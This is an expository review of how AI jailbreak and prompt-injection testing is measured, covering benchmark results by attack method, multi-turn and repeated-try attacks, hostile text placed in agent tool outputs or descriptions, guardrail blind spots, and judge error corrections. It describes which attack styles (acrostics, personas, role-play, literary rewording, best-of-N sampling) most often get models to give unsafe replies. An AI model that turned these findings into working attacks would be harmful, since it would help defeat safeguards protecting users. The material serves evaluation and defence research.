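Test suites can also divide results by attack method, which may show a model's weak spots more clearly. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (September 2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues published a Chinese-language benchmark that allows both comparisons. Most of them work for the Chinese technology companies iFLYTEK and SparkShield. They wrote 538 plain requests and statements covering 269 risks, then used 21 attack methods to turn them into 8,877 harder prompts. Four open models (Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5) each answered every prompt once.

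Three AI judges labelled each of the 37,660 replies, and a fourth reviewed their disagreements. Human experts checked 20% of the replies the first three judges agreed on and up to 80% of the rest, depending on how much the judges disagreed.

Without an attack, the models gave unsafe replies to between 0.9% and 3.4% of prompts. Under attack, their rates ranged from 11.7% for Qwen3.5 to 30.1% for Kimi-K2.5. Averaged over the models, the rates for the seven harm categories differed by only about five points, from 18.3% for illegal activities to 23.6% for the residual category "Other".

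The averages hide differences between the models. Kimi-K2.5 had the highest escape rate in six categories, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest for sexual content, at 32.1%. Illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe replies but the highest rate of replies that gave practical help, 13.3%, so a team that ranked its repairs by escape rate alone would address that category last. For violence and terrorism, 20.9% of replies were unsafe but only 7.7% gave practical help.

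The method of attack affected the rate of unsafe replies much more than the category of harm did. Yang and colleagues applied nine of the methods to the same 269 statements, so differences in subject cannot explain the gap between methods. The average rate of unsafe replies ranged from about 10% for requests to write in a particular genre to 91% for a type of acrostic puzzle. The models had different weaknesses here too. Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe replies to 59.6% of prompts that used one well-known persona, while Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 were fairly resistant to personas but vulnerable to acrostics and scrambled text.

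Strict labelling may inflate some of these rates. In one published case, a model faithfully translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures. The reference label is "unsafe", partly because the translation carried no health warning, although many users would call it correct. Ready-made judges, by contrast, miss unsafe replies. Yang and colleagues tried seven, and the best caught only about a quarter of the unsafe replies to the most successful acrostic attack, so a team that relied on one of these judges could miss its model's worst weakness.

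*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker can adapt over a conversation. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells this kind of testing. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Cisco used its own labelling process to decide which attacks had succeeded, and the paper gives no error rate for it. The table shows results for some of the models.

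| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded about nine times as often against Gemini 3 Pro as against Nova 2 Lite, but a buyer who looked only at single-turn rates would prefer Gemini 3 Pro.

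The two columns differ in more than the number of turns. An attacker in a conversation can open with their best single prompt, so extra turns should never help the defence if everything else is equal. Yet Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations, which suggests that the two sets of attacks differ in content or difficulty. Grok 4.1 Fast provides a cleaner comparison because it went through the same evaluation with reasoning on and off. Its multi-turn rate was about half as high with reasoning on.

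Conley and Chang also divided the conversations into five attack strategies. The average success rate ranged only from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points. The model therefore mattered more than the strategy, whereas in the Chinese benchmark the attack method mattered more than the model. These results depend on how varied the attacks and models are in each study.

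Cisco's rates by harm category, which range from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder, are weaker evidence. Most models faced only five attacks in each category, so a single reply could change a model's rate by 20 points. Cisco also deliberately chose challenging prompts for some sensitive subjects, including violence, which may explain part of the gap. The whole collection favours attacks with high success rates, which raises the absolute figures. Cisco sells testing, so it benefits from high figures, but it has no obvious reason to favour one developer's models over another's.

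### Guardrails with uneven coverage

A guardrail stops some kinds of harm much better than others, so adding one changes the categories in which a product is weak. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, in *GUARDSET-X*. They extracted over 1,000 rules from published policies and had loosely restricted language models write examples that broke each rule. They then had models turn these into harmless examples on the same subject. They scored the guardrails' verdicts against each example's intended label.

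The main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for which a perfect score is 1. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really break a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking examples that the guardrail flags. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the guardrails had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

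Part of that gap may come from the tests. A message alone often doesn't show whether the writer is who he claims to be, and machine-made labels may be least reliable in such cases. Some low scores also reflect what a product is for. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which was built to filter hateful, sexual and violent content, caught none of the finance violations, such as insider trading and money laundering. A bank that relied on it would still be unprotected against them.

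A newer version of a model can score worse in one category while improving overall. Across 23 categories of Instagram's rules, the average F1 of Meta's LlamaGuard rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Its F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692 over the same versions, but its F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

Kang and colleagues controlled for difficulty more carefully when they tested attacks on the guardrails themselves. They took only rule-breaking examples that the five strongest guardrails had all flagged, then added text designed to evade detection. WildGuard missed 19.8% of the altered examples on average, while Granite Guardian (5B) missed 92.8%, even though Granite Guardian had the better F1 score on ordinary examples in seven of 12 areas. Both guardrails had caught every original, so harder originals can't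 explain the difference. WildGuard's miss rate also varied by area. It was 3.6% in finance but 35.6% for examples based on European data-protection law.

Defences for agents can leave similar gaps. In one AgentDojo experiment, making the agent choose its tools before it read any untrusted data lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. But Debenedetti and colleagues note that in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. If all the remaining successful attacks were among those cases, the success rate there would be about 44%. An assistant that pays bills needs a payment tool, which an attacker could also use, so the 7.5% figure could be far too low for a bank.

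### The same attack in two places

A researcher can rule out the effect of an attack's wording by using identical text and changing only where it appears in the model's input. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 models in AgentDojo's four environments. They put the hostile text either in the output of a tool that the attacker controls or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool does. They kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the automatic check for success the same.

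Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% of the time through descriptions. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, with 54.9% through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (45%), the model that was safer in one location was more vulnerable in the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 50% of pairs. Some of the reversals may involve models with nearly equal rates, but a buyer who had tested only tool outputs would have learned very little about how the models ranked on descriptions.

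Most of the models had little hidden risk. For the median model, the worse of the two rates was only 1.4 points above the rate for tool outputs. The mean difference was 9.1 points, largely because of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

These differences seem to come from the models rather than from a few unusual tests. Sakib and colleagues used three environments to predict which location would be more dangerous for each model in the fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate resistance. A model sees a tool's description from the start but sees its output only after calling the tool, so some models may have done well on outputs because they saw the attack less often.

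The attack's location also affected how well defences worked. Repeating the user's instructions or marking untrusted text greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs but left the models much more exposed to attacks through tool descriptions. A filter that took tool descriptions into account reduced both.

Teams that write their own tests can check them against a model they know is less safe. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared safety-trained models with altered copies that had lost the tendency to refuse. In the more reliable set-ups, a randomly chosen run of the original scored higher than a randomly chosen run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. The same check could be useful for individual categories. If the altered copy does no worse in a category, the tests there are probably measuring something other than willingness to refuse.

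Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, as a Norwegian public agency might before choosing one. They used 36 scenarios and repeated each test ten times, with another AI model as judge. Among the largest models, Borealis had an average safety score of 43.7%, six points above Gemma, and fewer critical failures, 15.3% against 22.8%. In the scenarios about language, its critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's, but a gap that small could be noise. Even Borealis passed only 21.7% of the tests, so an agency could have good reason to reject both models, although Borealis was safer overall.

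## Experiments on judges and repeated attempts

An attack that fails once may work on the tenth try, and two judges may disagree about whether it worked. An escape rate therefore depends on the product, the number of tries each attack gets, and the judge.

### What an escape rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, compare escape rates to the results of clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who calls the new drug better is making a claim about future patients. Similarly, someone who calls a product safer because 2% of attacks on it succeeded, against 5% for a rival, is making a claim about attacks outside the suite.

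An escape rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues define that model by three things. The success criteria determine which replies are really undesirable. The distribution of attack goals describes what attackers want and how often. The conditions cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints. In an actual test, a list of prompts stands in for the goals and a judge for the success criteria, and either can be a poor substitute.

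Two rates can be compared if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another fails this requirement. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Giving both systems the same suite doesn't guarantee validity, because one developer may have trained on it. A larger suite narrows the error bars but doesn't correct a failure to meet either requirement.

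### One try or 392

If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
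|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for an established one called GCG. GCG searches automatically for a string of characters to add to a request, and it was given one reply per request. The new method varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection gives a success rate only modestly lower than counting a success whenever any reply works. The two rates therefore measure different things,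 and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is stronger. A fairer test would also have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

To measure the effect of the settings themselves, Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main setting for randomness). But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

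Both results are possible because the same average success rate can come from different spreads of success across requests. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. If ten always succeed and the other 90 succeed one time in nine, the one-try rate is still 20%, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success instead of none. CAISI's result for 25 attempts reflects the same kind of spread.

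Simply repeating a request is a strong attack. In 2024, Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request and compared them with a single try without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But anyone who reports a jailbreak's success over many tries needs to show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% figure illustrates the method but is weak evidence about current models.

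The number of tries to count depends on the threat model. If the bank locks an account after five suspicious uploads, a lone attacker whose attack has a 1% chance per try has about a 5% chance of succeeding. A thousand attackers with one try each would still get about ten successes in total. The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure, so it understates the chances of those who adapt. A bank that publishes an escape rate should at least also state the number of tries.

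### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Let *a* be the true escape rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real escapes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags as escapes. On average, the reported rate is

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

If the true escape rate is 1% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the reported rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. In 1,000 tests, the judge would flag about nine real escapes and 20 harmless replies, so about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. The judge classifies about 98% of replies correctly but still nearly triples the rate, because harmless replies outnumber escapes 990 to ten.

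The error can also go the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the judge in this example, the crossover is at a true rate of about 17%, and well-defended products will mostly fall below that.

False alarms build up over repeated tries, just as real successes do. With a 2% false positive rate and 50 tries per request, a judge would count 64% of requests as successful attacks against a system that never failed. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, therefore recommend checking successes by hand, especially for attacks that use many tries. Some of the 83% for plain repetition could also be false alarms, because an automated classifier decided which replies counted as successes.

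*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open models, used an automated judge to flag replies that seemed harmful, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged replies. They rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, although the labelling rules counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked. One of the attacks, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 small random variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

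Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these flagged replies. They would do better in ordinary use, because the sample excluded all the replies the first judge had passed, which were mostly plain refusals. But the escape rate counts flagged replies, so errors on them matter most. Using a panel of judges did not fix the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

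Judges seem to do better when an attack has to leave a visible trace. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for agents, people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts against records of what the agent had done, and agreed with 98% of the final judge's verdicts. Every error they found was a false alarm, in which the judge reported a successful attack although the required action had not happened.

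### Correcting the reported rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the example, (2.88% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) gives the true rate of 1%. A team can estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for chance in both this sample and the main test.

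The correction works only if the judge flags real escapes more often than harmless replies, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. PolyGuard, a ready-made judge, failed this condition in the Chinese-language benchmark by Yang and colleagues, where it flagged 43% of the unsafe replies to disguised requests and 69% of the safe ones. With such a judge, the formula would turn a higher reported rate into a lower estimate of the true rate.

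A more common problem arises when the escape rate is low, because a small error in the estimated FPR can be as large as the escape rate. Suppose the bank's staff check 100 harmless replies to estimate the judge's 2% FPR. If the judge flags only one, the corrected rate is 2.1%, twice the true figure. If it flags three, the corrected rate is below zero. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, checking 500 harmless replies would leave the corrected rate with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way, even with unlimited tests. Cutting that to half a point would take about 3,800 replies.

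When a product has few escapes, it takes less work to read everything the judge flags, which in the example is 29 replies out of 1,000. Removing the 20 false alarms leaves 9 escapes, a rate of 0.9%. The true rate is 1%, because the judge missed one escape. The staff can't learn how many escapes a judge misses by reading only the flagged replies, so they should also read a sample of the replies it passed.

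### One judge, two systems

A judge's errors may not cancel out when a team compares two systems, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true escape rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the first appears to have a rate of 46% and the second 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of escapes and 16% of safe replies from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. For a fair comparison, the mix of misses and false alarms also has to be the same for both systems.

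Real judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful reply but rarely made that mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

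Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the attack success rates measured by the two judges varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. Retraining a model can therefore change its apparent safety by changing its style of reply.

Labelling a fresh sample for every system makes the correction expensive. Lee and colleagues show that one labelled sample can still give unbiased results when the true escape rate changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a reply is really an escape and not on which system wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies what happens when that assumption fails.

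Fiedler measures a judge's quality as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by this number, so when a judge's quality is 0.1, the correction multiplies any mismatch between systems by ten. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in quality between systems, a shared correction made the comparison worse than using the raw verdicts.

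Fiedler then had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's quality was about 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. Applying the same correction to both models in that subject put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to attacks, although this experiment used exam answers. The evidence favours labelling a sample for each system, at least until a team has checked that the judge treats them alike.

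### Two judges, the same replies

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) kept the attacks and replies the same and changed only the judge. They studied Garak, a widely used open-source program that sends known attacks to a model and scores the replies. Most of its built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for certain words. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and had Grok-4.1 judge the replies as well.

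The default judge and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those. They disagreed on 97% of replies in the "Misleading" category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims. Erez and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 as a referee in the 22 categories, and it agreed with the default judges 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89%. The default judges did better in four categories, so the best scanner would use both kinds of judge. Replacing every default judge with Grok-4.1 added about $5 to a scan that cost roughly $15.

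Erez and colleagues conclude that reported scores can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the judge. They calculate this margin for each category as the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and the referee disagree. The margin is a worst case, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out in a rate. The referee is also a model, and one of the researchers checked it by labelling 200 replies. The two agreed on 93%, but the sample included only about eight replies per category. The large disagreements are strong evidence that the choice of judge matters, but the exact accuracy figures are less certain.

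Error rates from Yang and colleagues show how far apart ready-made judges can be. About 20% of the replies to their disguised requests were unsafe according to the reference labels. The judge-error formula gives the rate that each judge would report for the same replies:

| Judge | Unsafe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged | Rate it would report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 7% |
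| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 64% |

YuFeng-XGuard comes closest to the reference rate, but it misses more than a third of the unsafe replies, and its false alarms offset those misses in the rate. A team that used its flags to decide what to repair would waste nearly half its effort.

The errors also vary by type of attack, so one category can look weaker than another mainly because judges misclassify its replies. PolyGuard flagged at least 98% of the safe replies to three kinds of role-play prompt. About half of the seven judges flagged 42% or more of the safe replies to requests split into fragments.

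Small judges can also underrate severe failures. Gautam and colleagues used models of several sizes to judge the same conversations and took GPT-5's verdicts as the standard. A judge with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rated 44% of the severe failures as minor or as passes. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it judged again. A team that picks a small judge to save money could therefore miss severe failures.

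They also found that the model under test explained more of the variation in scores than the judge did, and that the attacker model explained slightly more than the judge. A single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100 for safety-trained models, but an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9.

### Noise before the judge sees a reply

Beyer and colleagues examine noise at every stage of a test, starting with the prompts. Common public collections have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a smaller selection, sometimes as few as 40. With 75 successes in 150 tests, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, and it accounts only for random variation in the choice of prompts.

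An attack's measured success rate also depends on implementation details that published results rarely report. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with small, reasonable changes in set-up, such as the exact format that marks the user's turn and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and without a system prompt it fell to 47%. Mishandling a single invisible space character could cut an attack's success rate by 28%, making the model seem safer than it is.

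Attacks also differ in how much computation they use. Researchers usually report the success rate at whatever amount they had available, so a new attack may look better only because it used more. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same amount of computation, or comparing how much each attack needs to reach the same success rate.

They also present the arguments against their own position. Larger suites cost more and would shut out poorly funded researchers, while a small one is enough to show a large effect. No judge will ever be perfect, because language is ambiguous, but judges have been improving. Other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measures. These are good reasons to keep running imperfect tests, but they don't help a bank choose between two products with escape rates of 2% and 3%, because noise from any one of these stages could easily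 produce a difference that small.

### Harmless requests in harmful collections

If a test's request is harmless, the test is invalid even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the collection by Chu and colleagues because its requests succeeded so often on their own. The collection has 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. When each request was sent once, without an attack, between 31% and 52% succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories the rate reached 80% to 94%.

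Many of the requests were harmless. For example, the adult-content category includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully and another about how adult-content creators manage their online presence. Answering them would not violate the AI companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and would clearly have been acceptable for two. The other seven were borderline. Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, without supplying the details it would need. A model can answer yes and ask for more information without producing any campaign material. Chu and colleagues had concluded that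 attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The audit undermines that conclusion, even though it covers only ten requests and relies on the auditors' reading of the policy.

The bank could make the same mistake in its category for improper financial advice. If 20 of the 200 tests ask what an interest rate is, and the judge counts any answer as an escape, an assistant that answers them will have an escape rate of at least 10% in that category. Beyer and colleagues recommend that public collections include only requests that most or all developers would consider harmful. For its own suite, the bank can ask its compliance staff to read every request and decide whether answering it would break a rule.

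Even without such mistakes, some categories may contain harder requests than others. Chouldechova and colleagues still accept a comparison between categories if each set of requests reflects what people ask a deployed product. The two rates then measure how often the product misbehaves on each subject in normal use, but they don't show that it is inherently weaker on one of them.

### Red teaming without a rate

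Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Testers looking for new failures don't need a representative set of goals, a fixed number of tries or a judge with known error rates. If a tester gets the bank's assistant to move a customer's money once, and the bank's records confirm the transfer, the developers have enough evidence to start a repair.

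## Experiments that test tuned systems with unfamiliar attacks

Developers usually know the attacks in their own suite, and the companies that train models and guardrails know the popular public ones. A low escape rate on those attacks may not hold for attacks that neither group has seen. To test this, some researchers send a system unfamiliar prompts, usually once each, while others study a particular defence and keep adjusting their attack until it works.

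### Overfitting and narrow coverage

A system can do worse on new attacks for two different reasons. Suppose a guardrail misses 30% of the attacks in the bank's suite and 30% of other attacks. After the developers tune it on the suite, it misses 2% of the suite's attacks and 28% of the others. The tuning created that gap through overfitting, which is one way optimisation distorts a score, as Goodhart's law predicts.

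Suppose instead that, before any tuning, the guardrail missed 2% of the suite's attacks and 28% of the others. Then the suite's coverage was narrow, because it lacked the attacks that work.

The bank is equally exposed in both cases, but a suite with narrow coverage needs more kinds of attack, while overfitting requires held-out tests. Running old and new attacks both before and after tuning would show which problem is present, but few published experiments do this.

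### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Young took 1,300 of them from published collections and created the other 145 for the study. Most of the new prompts give a plausible professional or personal reason for the request. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 percentage points.

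These figures count all correct verdicts, including those on harmless prompts, and the two sets have different mixes. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31 points, without having detected anything. Young's totals imply roughly how many of the harmful prompts each guardrail caught:

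| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the different mix of prompts accounts for nearly all of its 26-point drop. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, caught a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set.

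Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small gap doesn't show that it is a good guardrail. It missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and blocked 34% of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases, it answered the request instead of classifying it. A guardrail that classified prompts at random would have no gap, which is a weakness in Young's proposal to use generalisation, rather than overall accuracy, as the main measure of a guardrail.

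Young suspects that Qwen3Guard was trained on some of the public prompts, but acknowledges that he can't prove it. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the training data had more than 1.19 million samples, including many that language models generated from seed prompts. The report gives no source for the seeds, so outsiders can't tell whether they overlap with Young's public set.

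The new prompts may also be harder, and some hardly look like attacks. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. In another, the user asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Young counts a guardrail as wrong if it lets these through. The experts who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but Qwen3Guard follows a different policy, and none of its harm categories obviously covers a refund request.

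Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would block and others would allow. Counting that label as unsafe rather than safe raises the 8B model's F1 score from 76.0 to 91.4 on one public collection and lowers it from 82.8 to 68.9 on another. Disagreement about what counts as harmful can alone change a score by about 15 points.

The new set has 145 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, so chance could explain Granite Guardian's fall but not Qwen3Guard's. A more serious concern is that Young expected guardrails to do worse on sophisticated attacks when he created the prompts. He acknowledges that this expectation may have led him to favour styles likely to succeed.

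The study is good evidence that several leading guardrails have narrow coverage, since they miss many prompts of this kind. It doesn't show that tuning on public prompts caused the fall. A better test would use new prompts written in the same style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of those too, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation for the fall.

### The same prompts, familiar and unfamiliar

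When an experiment compares old and new prompts, the new ones may be harder. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) avoided this problem by using the same prompts as both old and new. Fomin combined 18 public collections containing about 105,000 hostile and harmless prompts, then trained simple classifiers to tell hostile prompts from harmless ones using a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it reads a prompt.

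In the usual test, a classifier is trained on part of every collection and tested on the rest. In Fomin's stricter test, it is trained on every collection except one and tested on that one. He scored both tests with the AUC, the chance that the classifier rates a random hostile prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A classifier using activations from Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one, where it had not trained on other prompts from the same source. Across four models, the AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower in the stricter test. The difference also varied widely between prompt collections. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one collection, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

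The classifiers may have learned to recognise collections instead of attacks. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, and 11 of the 17 collections in the stricter test were entirely hostile or entirely harmless, so the source was often enough to determine the label. However, removing 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Leaving out a collection can also remove the only training examples of some kind of attack. The gap therefore probably comes from both overfitting to sources and narrow coverage in the training data.

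Teams that rely on held-out sets can miss this problem if those sets come from the same sources as the training data. Six of the collections came with official test sets of this kind, and the classifiers scored an AUC of 0.997 on them despite never having seen them. If the bank splits its 1,000 attacks at random and tunes on 800, testing on the other 200 will expose a setting that won by luck, but not a guardrail that has learned the habits of whoever wrote all 1,000. To detect that, the bank needs held-out attacks from a different author.

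### A perfect score and a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report the largest fall. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, scored an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that partly overlap with public data. It scored 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection they treated as unseen. They read this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks.

Fomin's results suggest a simpler explanation. ProtectAI v2 probably failed because its coverage is narrow: it detects prompt injection, and the harmful half of those 200 prompts consists of plain harmful requests with no attack wording. The detector also caught none of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's collections.

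The F1 of zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 at any threshold, but half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667.

The drop in the score of their own detector, GuardNet, is better evidence of overfitting. GuardNet scored 0.92 on the 50 prompts but 0.71 on JailbreakBench, barely above the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every prompt. The 0.92 came from the threshold that scored highest on the 50 prompts, and the standard threshold gave only 0.77. The developers had also compared at least eight versions on those prompts. Luck therefore probably accounts for some of the 0.92, as it did for the score of the best of the bank's 20 guardrail settings. It is impossible to say how much, because the two sets also contain different kinds of prompt.

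### Known requests in literary forms

Another way to make a prompt unfamiliar is to keep the request but change how it is written. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to restate harmful requests from AILuminate, an established safety benchmark, in five literary and scholarly forms. It tested the restated requests on 31 models current in the spring of 2026. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the restated ones about 55%, with averages for the five forms between 37% and 65%.

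Unsafe-reply rates on the original requests were a poor guide to rates on the restated ones. The published differences imply that Anthropic's models gave unsafe replies to about 3% of the original requests and Moonshot AI's to about 2%. On the restated requests, the rates were 17% for Anthropic and 74% for Moonshot AI. Among individual models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 81.0%.

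The absolute rates may be too high, because the three AI judges that labelled the replies saw only the replies and were told to choose "unsafe" when uncertain. The same instructions produced a rate of just 3.84% for the original requests, so they can't explain the whole difference. They could explain some of it, since a judge is more likely to be uncertain about a long literary analysis than about a plain refusal.

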